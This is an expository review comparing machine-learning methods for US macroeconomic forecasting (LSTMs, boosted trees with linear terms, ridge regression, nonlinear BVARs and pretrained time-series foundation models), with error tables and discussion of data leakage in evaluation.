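*Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* contains the newest large test of an LSTM on US quarterly data. In it, Goulet Coulombe reuses forecasts that he had made with two colleagues. The LSTM is DeepAR, which Amazon's researchers designed to learn from many related series at once. It has two layers of 400 units, and the second layer alone has about 1.3 million weights. The comparison also includes a Bayesian linear regression with strong shrinkage and the hemisphere network, a feed-forward network with separate parts for the forecast and its uncertainty. All the models use the 248 series in FRED-QD.

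The table gives RMSEs for GDP growth relative to an autoregression. The figures leave out 2020.

| Model | h=1, 2007–2019 | h=4, 2007–2019 | h=1, 2007–2022 | h=4, 2007–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAR (LSTM) | 0.92 | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.46 |
| Hemisphere network | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Bayesian linear regression | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

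DeepAR beat the autoregression by 7% or 8% one quarter ahead, but the linear regression using the same data did about as well or better. Four quarters ahead, DeepAR was no better than the autoregression. For inflation, its RMSE was within 2% of the autoregression's at both horizons when the test period ran to 2019, and 7% lower when it ran to 2022.

DeepAR's estimates of uncertainty were much worse. Goulet Coulombe also scored the six models on the probability each had assigned to the actual outcome, and DeepAR had the lowest average score. The hemisphere network had the highest and was also the most accurate for GDP in three of the table's four columns. It has no recurrent state, so its advantage must come from something else, such as its structure or the averaging of many training runs.

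A second test in the same paper covers more horizons and more recent quarters. It uses a feed-forward network with three 400-unit layers and does not include an LSTM. Ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients of a linear model, is the natural comparison. The RMSEs below are relative to an AR(4). The later period starts in 2022 for GDP and unemployment and in 2021 for inflation, and ends in early 2025.

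| Target | Horizon | Network, 2007–2019 | Ridge, 2007–2019 | SPF, 2007–2019 | Network, later | Ridge, later | SPF, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 1 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1.14 | 0.95 | 1.20 |
| GDP growth | 2 | 1.08 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1.28 | 0.93 | 1.31 |
| GDP growth | 4 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Unemployment | 1 | 0.94 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.41 | 1.14 | 1.15 |
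| Unemployment | 2 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.29 | 1.02 | 0.92 |
| Unemployment | 4 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Inflation | 1 | 0.99 | 1.05 | 0.86 | 1.29 | 1.44 | 1.59 |
| Inflation | 2 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 1.01 | 1.24 | 1.29 |
| Inflation | 4 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 1.26 | 1.00 |

Before the pandemic, the network was more accurate than ridge regression in eight of the nine cases. The gap was two points for GDP and 9 to 11 points for inflation two and four quarters ahead. After the pandemic, the network was less accurate than ridge regression for unemployment. For inflation, it was still more accurate than ridge regression but no longer more accurate than the autoregression. The later samples have only 13 or 17 quarters, and the low ratios for GDP four quarters ahead mostly reflect a few very large errors by the autoregression.

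Goulet Coulombe is mainly interested in how reliably a model beats the autoregression. He treats the autoregression's squared error minus the model's as a return on an investment, and divides the average return by a downside measure, the root mean square of all the returns with positive ones set to zero. Investors call this the Sortino ratio. In the invented year used earlier to explain RMSE, the loss differences were −0.75, −0.75, 6.75 and −0.75. Their mean is 1.125 and the downside measure is 0.65, so the ratio is 1.73.

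For GDP one quarter ahead before the pandemic, the network and the SPF had almost the same RMSE, but the network's Sortino ratio was 1.09 and the survey's was 1.80. For unemployment four quarters ahead, the network reduced the mean squared error by 18% and had a Sortino ratio of 0.5, while a random forest reduced the error by 20% and had a ratio of 4.8. The network therefore did much worse than the autoregression in some quarters, despite its average gain.

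For inflation, Goulet Coulombe favours a version of the hemisphere network with separate blocks for expectations, the output gap and commodity prices. One quarter ahead, its RMSE was 11% below the autoregression's before the pandemic and 4% below it afterwards. He writes that it was the only model with a positive average return after 2021, but in his results the RMSE of kernel ridge regression, a nonlinear relative of ridge regression, was 6% below the autoregression's. Four quarters ahead in the later period, the hemisphere network's RMSE was 24% above the autoregression's, while kernel ridge regression's was 24% below it.

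### Horizon, benchmark and number of inputs

The table shows each recurrent network's GDP forecast error divided by that of the best-matched linear model in the same test, which makes the tests easier to compare. It covers the periods before the pandemic.

| Test | Inputs | Linear model | Next quarter | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yavuz and colleagues, GRU | 5 quarterly | BVAR | 1.09 | – |
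| Graham, LSTM | 5 quarterly | VAR(4) | 1.28 | 1.98 |
| Jung and colleagues, US RNN | 45 quarterly | Elastic net | 1.67 | – |
| *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*, DeepAR | 248 quarterly | Bayesian regression | 1.03 | 1.18 |
| Longo and colleagues, LSTM | 138 monthly | Factor model, moving intercept | 0.93 | 0.96 |

With quarterly inputs, whether five or 248, the recurrent network was always less accurate than a linear model. It was more accurate only once, with monthly inputs. Németh and Hadházi's GRU nowcasts, at 0.94, fit the same pattern.

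Monthly data may suit recurrent networks, since they offer three times as many time steps and show a downturn sooner. But both wins were over factor models, which extract their components without regard to GDP and can be weak benchmarks. In Goulet Coulombe's test, ridge regression forecast GDP more accurately than an autoregression with added factors at every horizon and in both periods. In Singapore, where Attolico ran penalised regressions and a GRU on the same data, the penalised regressions were also much more accurate than the factor model. The recurrent networks' advantage of 6% or 7% could therefore disappear against a penalised regression on the same monthly US series.

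## Boosted trees and mixed linear-nonlinear models on quarterly data

In Fen and Undavia's test, AutoML chose boosted trees for the first three quarters ahead, and its advantage over linear models was largest for the first two. But trees approximate linear relationships poorly, and much of what predicts next quarter's unemployment or production is close to linear. Goulet Coulombe designed LGB+ to address this weakness by adding linear terms to LightGBM. In May 2026 he published a test on six quarterly US variables, with an AR(4) as the benchmark. The test included no VAR or DSGE models, so it gives only indirect evidence of how LGB+ compares with them.

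### How a line competes with a tree

Ordinary boosting adds a small tree at every step. LGB+ prepares two candidates and keeps one:

1. Draw a random part of the training quarters and compute the residuals of the current forecast.
2. Fit a small tree to these residuals.
3. Draw a random subset of the predictors, find the one most correlated with the residuals, and fit a straight line to it.
4. Multiply each candidate by the learning rate and add it to the current forecast, which gives two possible new forecasts.
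5. Score both on the quarters left out of the draw, and keep the one with the smaller squared error.

Suppose the chosen predictor is new claims for unemployment insurance, and the residual rises by 0.5 for each standard deviation that claims rise. With a learning rate of 0.1, the linear candidate adds 0.055 to the forecast when claims are 1.1 standard deviations above average and 0.15 when they are 3 above. A tree that splits at 1 standard deviation above average adds about 0.08 in both cases. The linear candidate will usually predict the left-out quarters better if the true relationship is a straight line, while the tree will usually do better if unemployment responds only to large jumps in claims.

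Each step adds either a tree or a line, so the forecast is the sum of a linear part and a tree part. The linear part closely resembles a LASSO regression, because predictors that are never selected keep a coefficient of zero and the others get small coefficients.

With about 250 training quarters, few are left over to judge each step, so an unrepresentative handful can lead to the wrong choice. Goulet Coulombe therefore also tested an alternating version, which repeatedly adds a fixed number of trees (5 to 20 works well) and then one line. LGB+ forecasts tend to stay too close to the average, so he rescales them by a factor estimated on the training data, but he does not rescale the alternating version's forecasts.

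### GDP and unemployment before the pandemic

The predictors come from FRED-QD. Goulet Coulombe adds four lags and three moving averages of the series, plus four principal components. The training data begin in 1961. The first test period runs from 2007Q2 to 2019Q4, and the second from 2022Q1 to 2025Q1, which is only 13 quarters.

The table gives RMSEs relative to the AR(4), before and after the pandemic. Kernel ridge is a version of ridge regression that can fit curves, and TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on simulated tables of data.

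| Target | h | Random forest | LightGBM | LGB+ | Alternating | Ridge | Kernel ridge | Network | TabPFN | SPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 1 | 0.93 → 1.06 | 1.02 → 1.40 | 0.91 → 1.07 | 0.91 → 1.13 | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.84 → 1.11 | 0.89 → 1.14 | 0.90 → 1.02 | 0.90 → 1.20 |
| GDP growth | 2 | 0.93 → 1.21 | 0.98 → 1.29 | 1.10 → 1.17 | 1.09 → 1.25 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 1.04 → 1.15 | 1.08 → 1.28 | 0.99 → 1.06 | 0.93 → 1.31 |
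| GDP growth | 4 | 1.00 → 0.65 | 1.02 → 0.88 | 1.04 → 0.61 | 1.14 → 0.56 | 0.97 → 0.66 | 0.94 → 0.67 | 0.95 → 0.60 | 0.92 → 0.53 | 0.93 → 0.76 |
| Unemployment | 1 | 0.86 → 1.43 | 0.86 → 1.51 | 0.67 → 1.39 | 0.68 → 1.41 | 1.04 → 1.14 | 1.29 → 3.11 | 0.94 → 1.41 | 0.84 → 0.86 | 1.07 → 1.15 |
| Unemployment | 2 | 0.95 → 1.89 | 0.92 → 2.91 | 0.71 → 1.69 | 0.84 → 1.31 | 0.99 → 1.02 | 1.32 → 2.56 | 0.90 → 1.29 | 0.87 → 1.22 | 0.94 → 0.92 |
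| Unemployment | 4 | 0.90 → 1.45 | 0.85 → 1.46 | 0.87 → 1.56 | 0.99 → 1.16 | 0.95 → 0.59 | 1.30 → 2.00 | 0.91 → 0.82 | 0.72 → 1.08 | 0.91 → 0.49 |

For GDP growth before the pandemic, plain LightGBM was no better than the autoregression. The RMSE of LGB+ was 9% lower at one quarter but 10% higher at two and 4% higher at four. Goulet Coulombe writes that the hybrids consistently outperform plain LightGBM, which is wrong for GDP beyond the next quarter. Ridge regression, which has no trees, matched LGB+ at one quarter and was more accurate at the other two horizons. None of the one-quarter differences from the autoregression is significant. The largest Diebold-Mariano statistic is 1.56, for the SPF, and the statistic for LGB+ is 1.03.

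LGB+ did much better on unemployment, with an RMSE a third below the autoregression's at one quarter and 29% below it at two. But its one-quarter statistic is 1.86, just short of significance, while the random forest's smaller gain of 14% has a statistic of 2.53. This suggests that a few quarters account for much of LGB+'s gain. The two models are also much closer on average absolute error, which gives less weight to large misses. LGB+'s error on this measure is 30% below the autoregression's, and the forest's is 26% below.

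To find out which variables mattered, Goulet Coulombe shuffled each one's values across quarters, separately in the linear part and the tree part, and measured how much the squared error rose. For unemployment one quarter ahead, past unemployment mattered most and worked through both parts, which makes sense because unemployment rises quickly in recessions and falls slowly afterwards. New unemployment insurance claims worked through the linear part. People file a claim before the statistics count them as unemployed, so this relationship is almost a matter of accounting, and part of LGB+'s success at this horizon is closer to nowcasting than to forecasting.

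Banks' willingness to lend was the most important variable two quarters ahead, again through the linear part. Stock prices contributed through the trees, and past unemployment had only a modest effect.

The alternating version's forecasts can also be rewritten as weighted averages of past outcomes, which shows which past quarters each one draws on. For the second quarter of 2009, it forecast a rise in unemployment of 0.98 points, against an actual rise of 1.03. In that forecast, the four quarters up to 2009Q1 had a combined weight of 0.35, and the four starting in 1974Q4, after the oil embargo, had 0.24.

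### The recession that did not come

After the pandemic, all the tree-based models forecast unemployment worse than the autoregression at every horizon. LightGBM's RMSE relative to the autoregression's rose from 0.92 to 2.91 at the two-quarter horizon. LGB+, which had been the most accurate model at the one-quarter horizon before 2020, had an RMSE 39% above the autoregression's.

The forecasts reflected signals that had preceded earlier recessions. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates quickly in 2022, and output of nondurable materials, which usually contracts sharply before a recession, also pointed to one. LightGBM forecast a large jump in unemployment that never happened, and LGB+ forecast a smaller one. Both the trees and the linear part contributed to the errors. Goulet Coulombe found that the linear part had begun to worsen forecasts of industrial production because it gave output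 of nondurable materials its historical weight.

The same approach worked for housing. For September 2022, the alternating version's forecast of housing starts gave the most weight to the preceding year and to 1981, when mortgage rates approached 18%. It gave almost none to the 2007–2008 housing crash, which came from bad loans rather than high rates. The model forecast the 2022 slowdown in housing starts well. Goulet Coulombe does not publish the 2022 weights for unemployment, but similar precedents would explain the false alarm.

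He writes that only the professional forecasters avoided predicting a recession, and that they did well in both periods except on inflation. The second claim holds for unemployment two and four quarters ahead. For industrial production, their forecasts were less accurate than the autoregression's at every horizon before the pandemic and more accurate at every horizon after it. Their GDP growth forecasts did well before the pandemic, but afterwards their RMSE was 20% above the autoregression's at one quarter and 31% above it at two, worse than most of the models. Ridge regression was the only model whose GDP forecasts beat the autoregression's at all three horizons in the later period. The paper reports ridge regression's results only in the appendix, not in its main table.

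Almost every model seems to have forecast GDP far better than the autoregression four quarters ahead, but probably because the collapse and rebound of mid-2020 distorted the autoregression's forecasts. A forecast for early 2022 made four quarters earlier uses data up to early 2021, so an AR(4)'s lags still include those quarters. Growth was 33% in the third quarter of 2020, so a coefficient of only 0.1 on that quarter moves the forecast by about three percentage points. The gains mostly disappear when measured by average absolute error. The random forest's ratio is 0.94 instead of 0.65, and ridge regression's is 0.96 instead of 0.66.

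A failing benchmark lowers the ratios, so it cannot explain unemployment ratios of 2 or 3, although Goulet Coulombe also gives it as a reason to be careful with those figures. Ratios that high come from either very poor forecasts or a benchmark with unusually small errors. They are also uncertain because they are based on only 13 quarters. Even LightGBM's ratio of 2.91 has a Diebold-Mariano statistic of only −1.21.

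### The other four variables

The table gives the same ratios for the remaining targets. The later period starts in 2021Q1 for all of them except industrial production.

| Target | h | Random forest | LightGBM | LGB+ | Alternating | Ridge | Kernel ridge | Network | TabPFN | SPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 1 | 1.01 → 1.06 | 1.01 → 1.28 | 1.01 → 0.97 | 0.88 → 1.69 | 1.12 → 0.96 | 1.06 → 1.36 | 0.99 → 1.61 | 1.12 → 1.37 | 1.21 → 0.89 |
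| Industrial production | 2 | 0.99 → 0.95 | 0.94 → 2.00 | 1.05 → 0.94 | 1.02 → 1.61 | 0.97 → 0.85 | 1.02 → 1.22 | 0.91 → 1.41 | 1.03 → 1.85 | 1.05 → 0.78 |
| Industrial production | 4 | 1.00 → 1.12 | 1.04 → 0.92 | 1.07 → 0.97 | 1.07 → 1.59 | 0.95 → 0.63 | 0.94 → 0.58 | 1.00 → 1.13 | 1.01 → 1.32 | 1.02 → 0.68 |
| Housing starts | 1 | 1.02 → 0.91 | 1.08 → 0.95 | 0.97 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 0.83 | 1.08 → 0.89 | 1.06 → 0.94 | 1.12 → 1.13 | 1.03 → 1.11 | 1.02 → 0.84 |
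| Housing starts | 2 | 1.03 → 0.96 | 1.03 → 1.10 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 1.04 → 1.15 | 1.02 → 0.94 | 1.02 → 0.98 | 1.11 → 1.39 | 1.02 → 0.97 | 1.03 → 0.99 |
| Housing starts | 4 | 1.00 → 1.13 | 1.03 → 1.44 | 1.05 → 1.27 | 1.02 → 1.45 | 1.00 → 1.01 | 0.98 → 1.00 | 1.04 → 1.39 | 0.98 → 1.10 | 1.04 → 1.15 |
| Inflation | 1 | 0.96 → 1.18 | 1.06 → 1.58 | 0.90 → 1.03 | 0.92 → 1.14 | 1.05 → 1.44 | 1.03 → 0.94 | 0.99 → 1.29 | 1.02 → 1.16 | 0.86 → 1.59 |
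| Inflation | 2 | 0.83 → 1.16 | 1.01 → 1.16 | 0.91 → 1.02 | 0.95 → 1.05 | 0.91 → 1.24 | 0.94 → 0.70 | 0.80 → 1.01 | 0.95 → 0.92 | 0.76 → 1.29 |
| Inflation | 4 | 0.90 → 1.22 | 0.87 → 1.25 | 0.91 → 1.18 | 0.87 → 1.20 | 0.96 → 1.26 | 0.88 → 0.76 | 0.87 → 1.07 | 1.12 → 1.01 | 0.80 → 1.00 |
| Term spread | 1 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 1.06 → 1.21 | 1.06 → 0.80 | 1.00 → 0.98 | 1.02 → 0.97 | 1.07 → 0.90 | 1.20 → 0.82 | 1.05 → 0.82 | – |
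| Term spread | 2 | 0.93 → 1.00 | 1.16 → 1.04 | 1.05 → 0.89 | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.93 → 0.94 | 0.91 → 0.90 | 0.95 → 0.98 | 0.89 → 0.90 | – |
| Term spread | 4 | 0.95 → 1.19 | 1.02 → 1.20 | 1.21 → 0.95 | 1.30 → 1.12 | 0.94 → 1.02 | 0.95 → 1.02 | 1.08 → 0.96 | 0.99 → 1.14 | – |

For industrial production one quarter ahead, the alternating version was the best model before the pandemic and the worst in the table afterward. For housing starts, no model beat the autoregression by more than 3% before 2020. Building permits had been by far the most useful predictor one quarter ahead, because builders need a permit before they can start, but including them made the alternating version's forecasts worse after the pandemic. A forecaster who picked a model for each target based on its record up to 2019 would often have chosen badly.

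### Testing one ingredient at a time

Machine-learning models differ from an autoregression in several ways at once, so comparing their accuracy does not show why one forecasts better. *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues, 2019) separated four of these differences: nonlinearity, the method of regularisation, how the settings are tuned, and the loss function minimised in training. It used monthly data from FRED-MD to forecast industrial production, unemployment, inflation, the term spread and housing starts 1 to 24 months ahead, from 1980 to 2017.

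They built dozens of models that differ in only one ingredient at a time. A factor model and a random forest that takes the same factors as inputs, for instance, differ only in nonlinearity. For each forecast they computed a score,

R² = 1 − (squared error) / (variance of the target)

and then regressed the scores on the models' ingredients, with a separate constant for every target, horizon and month. The constants remove the difference between easy months and hard ones. If the factor model predicts 20% of the variation in a variable and the forest 28%, the effect of nonlinearity is 8 points.

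Nonlinearity had by far the largest effect. It improved the forecasts in almost all cases, by up to 23 points, and mattered more at longer horizons. It helped more when economic uncertainty was high and credit was tight. It also helped more in expansions than in recessions, whereas Fen and Undavia's network lost its advantage when they removed the recessions.

The other three ingredients helped little. Replacing the factors with ridge regression, LASSO or a mixture of the two gave similar or worse forecasts on average, and sparse models sometimes lost 20 points. The alternative loss function, which ignores small errors, usually made forecasts worse.

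For tuning, five-fold cross-validation did about as well as the standard statistical criteria. This eases the concern that random folds can favour models that are too flexible. Validating on the last 25% of the training data did somewhat worse, mostly because of its results in recessions. That period may not include a recession, whereas the random folds cover the whole sample.

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues report consistent results for quarterly US data, including GDP growth, and a smaller effect of nonlinearity for Canada. But their main test used about 240 months of data at the start and nearly 700 by the end, far more observations than a quarterly forecaster has.

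Ridge and kernel ridge regression allow a similar comparison in the 2026 quarterly results, because they use the same kind of penalty and differ mainly in whether they can fit curves. Across six targets, three horizons and two periods, kernel ridge had the lower RMSE in 16 cases, ridge in 18, and they tied in two. For unemployment, kernel ridge was worse every time, by at least 24%. On this evidence, nonlinearity alone does not generally improve quarterly forecasts. Part of the disagreement with the earlier study may come from the test periods, since most of the earlier study's test period falls before 2007. The choice of baseline may matter too. The earlier study added nonlinearity to autoregressions and factor models, and in the 2026 test an autoregression with factors was a weak model for GDP. Its RMSE at the two-quarter horizon was 43% above the plain autoregression's in the pre-pandemic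 period.

### 224 predictors or nine

Chu and Qureshi (2021), in *Comparing Out-of-Sample Performance of Machine Learning Methods*, used different models to forecast US GDP growth one to four quarters ahead, first with 224 series from FRED-QD, then with nine that a screening procedure had picked for their close relationship with GDP. They trained each model on 45 quarters and used the next 15 to choose its settings, so the flexible models had very little data to learn from.

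With 224 predictors, a random forest and LASSO had the lowest typical errors one quarter ahead, and the forest was best at longer horizons. The boosted trees also did well, but the deep network was less accurate and an LSTM was worse still. With nine predictors, LASSO and ridge regression were the most accurate methods one quarter ahead, while the forest and a regression on principal components were better at longer horizons. LASSO kept all nine predictors, so it became an ordinary regression.

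Boosted trees and forests generally did better with the large set of predictors at short horizons. Ridge regression always did better with the small set of nine, because it shrinks weak predictors without removing them. However, if the screening used the whole sample, it chose those nine using data from the periods being forecast.

Chu and Qureshi then added a monthly index of business conditions, which combines six indicators ranging from weekly unemployment claims to GDP. At longer horizons, a linear regression on past growth and the index's latest monthly readings forecast about as well as or better than any of the machine-learning methods, including those with 224 predictors.

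These results appear as plots of errors over 142 overlapping samples, without significance tests. Each sample covers about 25 years and differs from the next by one quarter at each end, so the samples provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

### A BVAR with room for curves

LGB+ puts lines into a tree model. Clark, Huber and Koop (2025), in *A Flexible Approach to Augmenting a Bayesian VAR with Nonlinear Factors*, do the reverse and add trees to a linear BVAR:

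Y(t) = A·X(t) + Λ·μ(X(t)) + u(t)

X(t) holds two lags of all 22 quarterly US series, and A·X(t) is the usual linear VAR term. The term μ contains at most eight nonlinear functions, each a sum of 250 small trees. The coefficient matrix Λ sets how strongly each variable responds to each function. Related series such as output and employment can share a function, which reduces the risk of overfitting compared with learning a separate one for each of the 22 variables.

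A prior pulls Λ towards zero, so the model becomes an ordinary linear BVAR unless the data support nonlinear relationships. In simulations with 250 quarters from a linear economy, the model forecast about as well as the linear BVAR despite its extra flexibility.

Clark and his co-authors used the energy score to evaluate whole probability distributions instead of single forecasts. For one variable, the score is the average distance between draws from the forecast distribution and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two independent draws. Lower scores are better. If the outcome is 2, a forecast of 3 with certainty scores 1, and a forecast that gives equal chances to 1 and 3 scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The table shows the score of the version with eight functions relative to the linear BVAR's, for all 22 variables together.

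| Period | h=1 | h=4 | h=8 | h=12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2023 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 2002–2007 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 2008–2019 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2020–2023 | 1.06 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Over the whole period, adding the trees made almost no difference one quarter ahead, but improved the score by a statistically significant 11% or 12% at horizons of a year or more. A version with one nonlinear function did nearly as well as the one with eight.

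The nonlinear part is small, with a standard deviation less than a tenth of the linear part's for GDP growth, unemployment and the federal funds rate. For GDP growth and unemployment, it stays close to zero in normal times and becomes important around recessions, above all in 2008–09 and 2020. Even so, the federal funds rate had the largest and most consistent gains, over 30% at some horizons from 2008 to 2019, possibly because small corrections add up when the forecaster iterates the model over many quarters.

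These are scores for distributions, so part of the gain may come from better estimates of uncertainty rather than more accurate central forecasts. Clark and colleagues also compare their model with other VARs, not with an autoregression. In Edge and colleagues' test, a linear BVAR predicted GDP growth no better than an autoregression did, so a 10% improvement on a BVAR could be worth less than it seems.

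### Nonlinearity, predictors or shrinkage

For GDP growth, most of the gain seems to come from using many predictors with strong shrinkage. Ridge regression was as accurate as LGB+ one quarter ahead before the pandemic, and more accurate one and two quarters ahead afterwards. The autoregression with factors, which condenses the predictors before using them, did not beat the plain autoregression at any horizon in either period, so how a model uses the predictors matters as much as having them.

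Shrinkage alone did not improve forecasts of next-quarter unemployment. Ridge regression's ratio before the pandemic was 1.04, compared with 0.86 for plain LightGBM and 0.67 for LGB+. Most of LGB+'s forecast came from its linear part rather than its trees. Ridge regression spreads its weight over all the predictors, whereas LGB+ can concentrate on a few strong ones, such as past unemployment and insurance claims. Goulet Coulombe's comparison does not include a LASSO regression, which selects predictors in the same way but has no trees. Without one on the same data, it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from selection and how much from nonlinearity.

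The evidence for nonlinear models is strongest for inflation. The random forest was more accurate than ridge regression at all three horizons in both periods, and kernel ridge was more accurate than ridge regression in five of the six cases. After the pandemic, kernel ridge was the only model in the table to beat the autoregression at every horizon. In the augmented BVAR, the nonlinear part is also much larger for consumer price inflation than for GDP. For inflation, it is more than 40% of the linear part, but the forecasts clearly improved on the linear BVAR's only after 2020.

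## Models pretrained on other series or on simulated data

LGB+ and the augmented BVAR have to learn any nonlinear relationship from a few hundred quarters of US data. Developers train a time-series foundation model in advance on a very large number of other series, real or simulated. A forecaster then gives it the history of GDP or inflation and gets a forecast back, with little or no further training. TabPFN, which had mixed results in Goulet Coulombe's quarterly test, takes a similar approach to tables of data.

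### How fixed weights adapt to a new series

In *Chronos-2*, Guerron (2026) contrasts foundation models with two older approaches. Forecasters fit an ARIMA model to a single series, and a network such as DeepAR to a whole data set, as Fen and Undavia did when they pooled 50 countries. Developers train a foundation model once, and other people then apply it to series outside its training data.

It may seem odd that a model can forecast a new series without being fitted to it, since economists have to estimate even an AR(1) first. But estimating an AR(1) and forecasting with it amount to applying one fixed formula to the history. If y is the deviation from average,

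forecast = [Σ y(t)·y(t−1) / Σ y(t−1)²] × y(T)

The fraction is the least-squares coefficient, and y(T) is the latest value. For a history of 2, 1 and 0.5, the coefficient is 2.5/5 = 0.5, so the forecast is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Pretraining searches for a better forecasting formula. Software gives the network the first part of a series, scores its forecast of the rest, adjusts the weights to improve the score, and repeats this for millions of series. A network trained on many short, noisy series should learn to shrink unreliable estimates, such as a coefficient estimated from three observations, towards typical values, as a BVAR's prior does. The weights no longer have to be estimated from the 300 quarters of US data, so they add much less variance to the forecasts. But the forecasts can be biased if economies behave differently from the series used in pretraining.

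Most foundation models are transformers. They usually cut a series into patches of consecutive observations and use a mechanism called attention to decide how much each patch should count. For every pair of patches, the software computes a relevance score, and the weight on patch j is

weight on j = exp(score of j) / (sum of exp(score) over all patches)

Suppose the latest patch is a slump, one earlier slump has a score of 2, and three calm patches each have a score of 0. The earlier slump then gets 71% of the weight and each calm patch about 10%. The parameters that produce the scores are fixed, but the scores depend on the data, so the weights on past observations change with every new history. In a VAR, these weights stay the same until someone re-estimates the model.

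The training data often have little to do with economics. Salesforce trained MOIRAI on 27 billion observations, of which 60% concern energy, 18% transport and 0.1% economics and finance, according to slides by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2026).

Pretraining may help more by improving shrinkage than by finding nonlinear relationships. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained deep networks only on US data to forecast the next month's unemployment rate. They found that shrinkage was essential, while nonlinearity improved the forecasts only slightly.

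### Seeing the future and seeing revised data

Researchers usually test a model on past data, which is a problem if those data were also used to train it. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) describes two kinds of data leakage.

Temporal contamination means that the training data include the outcomes the model is later asked to forecast. Suppose a company trains a model on data up to 2024, including US unemployment, and a researcher gives it the figures up to September 2008 and asks it to forecast the next year. The weights already reflect what happened in 2009. The model can benefit even if it has not memorised the figures, because it may have learned from many related series that slumps like the one in autumn 2008 got worse, which no forecaster knew at the time.

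The same three economists had already encountered this problem in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (2024), which tested five foundation models. The listed training data for three of them, including the most accurate, contain many of the test series. Researchers can rarely fix this by retraining a model on data up to a chosen date, because the training data lack dates and the computing costs are too high.

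Revision bias comes from training a model on final figures when forecasters have only first estimates. The model learns relationships that may be weaker in those estimates. Revisions to US GDP growth average more than one percentage point at an annual rate, about half the size of the best one-quarter RMSEs in Fen and Undavia's test.

When researchers use a single recent vintage, ordinary models have the second problem too, so it affects every model in the test. Contamination helps only the pretrained model, so it can change the ranking. The cleanest test uses outcomes from after the model's release, but there are few of these. Amazon released Chronos-2, one of the most accurate foundation models, in October 2025, which leaves about four quarters of GDP to test it on so far.

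### How MACROCAST learns without real future data

Carriero and his co-authors designed MACROCAST to avoid both kinds of leakage. It has about one million parameters, compared with 120 million for Chronos-2, and it is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Its state H summarises the past and follows

H(t) = A(x(t))·H(t−1) + B(x(t))·x(t)

where x(t) is the latest data. In the linear state-space model described earlier, A and B are fixed. Here they depend on the data, so A could keep 90% of the old state after an ordinary month and 10% after a slump. A GRU's gates do something similar, but they also depend on the old state, so a computer has to work through the months one at a time. MACROCAST's equation is linear in the old state, which lets the computer process all the months in parallel.

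The network produces nine quantiles for each forecast, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, and the median serves as the point forecast. Training minimises the pinball loss. For a forecast q of the quantile τ and an outcome y,

loss = τ × (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is below

At τ = 0.9, the loss is 0.9 when the outcome is one point above the forecast and 0.1 when it is one point below. The average loss is therefore lowest when 90% of outcomes fall below the forecast.

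Training has two stages:

1. **Pretraining on invented series.** Software generates about ten million series, none of them from real data. Some have trends and seasonal cycles, some have sudden steps or spikes, and some return to an average that switches between two regimes. At each of 150,000 steps, the network sees the start of a series and forecasts the next 1 to 60 periods. This takes about 28 hours on one graphics processor, and it happens only once.
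2. **Fine-tuning on each data vintage.** For every month from August 1999, the economists take FRED-MD as it stood at the time. They estimate a factor model, several BVARs and an AR(2) for each series, and simulate 1,200 artificial panels from them. Each panel has 400 months of data on all the variables. They make another 900 panels by cutting the vintage itself into blocks of two to eight years and joining them in random order. The network then trains for 6,000 steps on random pieces of these panels, with the order of the variables shuffled and a little noise added. This takes nine minutes.

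Rearranged real data make up 43% of the training panels, so the paper's conclusion that the network never uses the actual data releases as training targets is not quite accurate. This causes no leakage, because those data were public at the time. The design still involves some hindsight, because the rules for making each series stationary come from a 2016 paper that used the full sample, and the people who designed the artificial series knew about the crises of 2008 and 2020.

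Outsiders can check the results, because the released model, *MacroCast*, comes with a separate set of weights for each vintage used in fine-tuning.

### Small gains on many monthly series

Carriero and colleagues forecast 123 monthly US series from August 1999 to December 2024, using only the data vintage available at each date. They scored the forecasts against figures published about six months after the month being forecast, and left out forecasts for January to June 2020. Their BVAR uses all the available series with six lags. They used Chronos-2 and a small version of MOIRAI 2 without further training. The table gives the median RMSE relative to an AR(1), with horizons in months, where 0 is the current month.

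| Horizon | BVAR | Factor model | Chronos-2 | MOIRAI 2, small | MACROCAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.007 | 0.977 | 0.952 | 0.984 | 0.959 |
| 1 | 0.991 | 0.979 | 0.977 | 0.983 | 0.971 |
| 3 | 1.017 | 1.004 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| 6 | 1.013 | 1.005 | 0.992 | 1.002 | 0.992 |
| 9 | 1.019 | 1.004 | 0.998 | 1.001 | 0.995 |
| 12 | 1.029 | 1.007 | 0.996 | 1.003 | 0.995 |

MACROCAST beat the AR(1) in about 80% of combinations of series and horizon, and in 86% at one month, counting any improvement, however small. For the median series, its RMSE was 3% lower than the AR(1)'s at one month and only 0.5% lower at twelve. Its main strength is that it was rarely much worse than the AR(1). At one month, its RMSE was more than 10% above the AR(1)'s for only about 1% of series. The BVAR and the factor model were that much worse than the AR(1) for about a quarter of series at twelve months.

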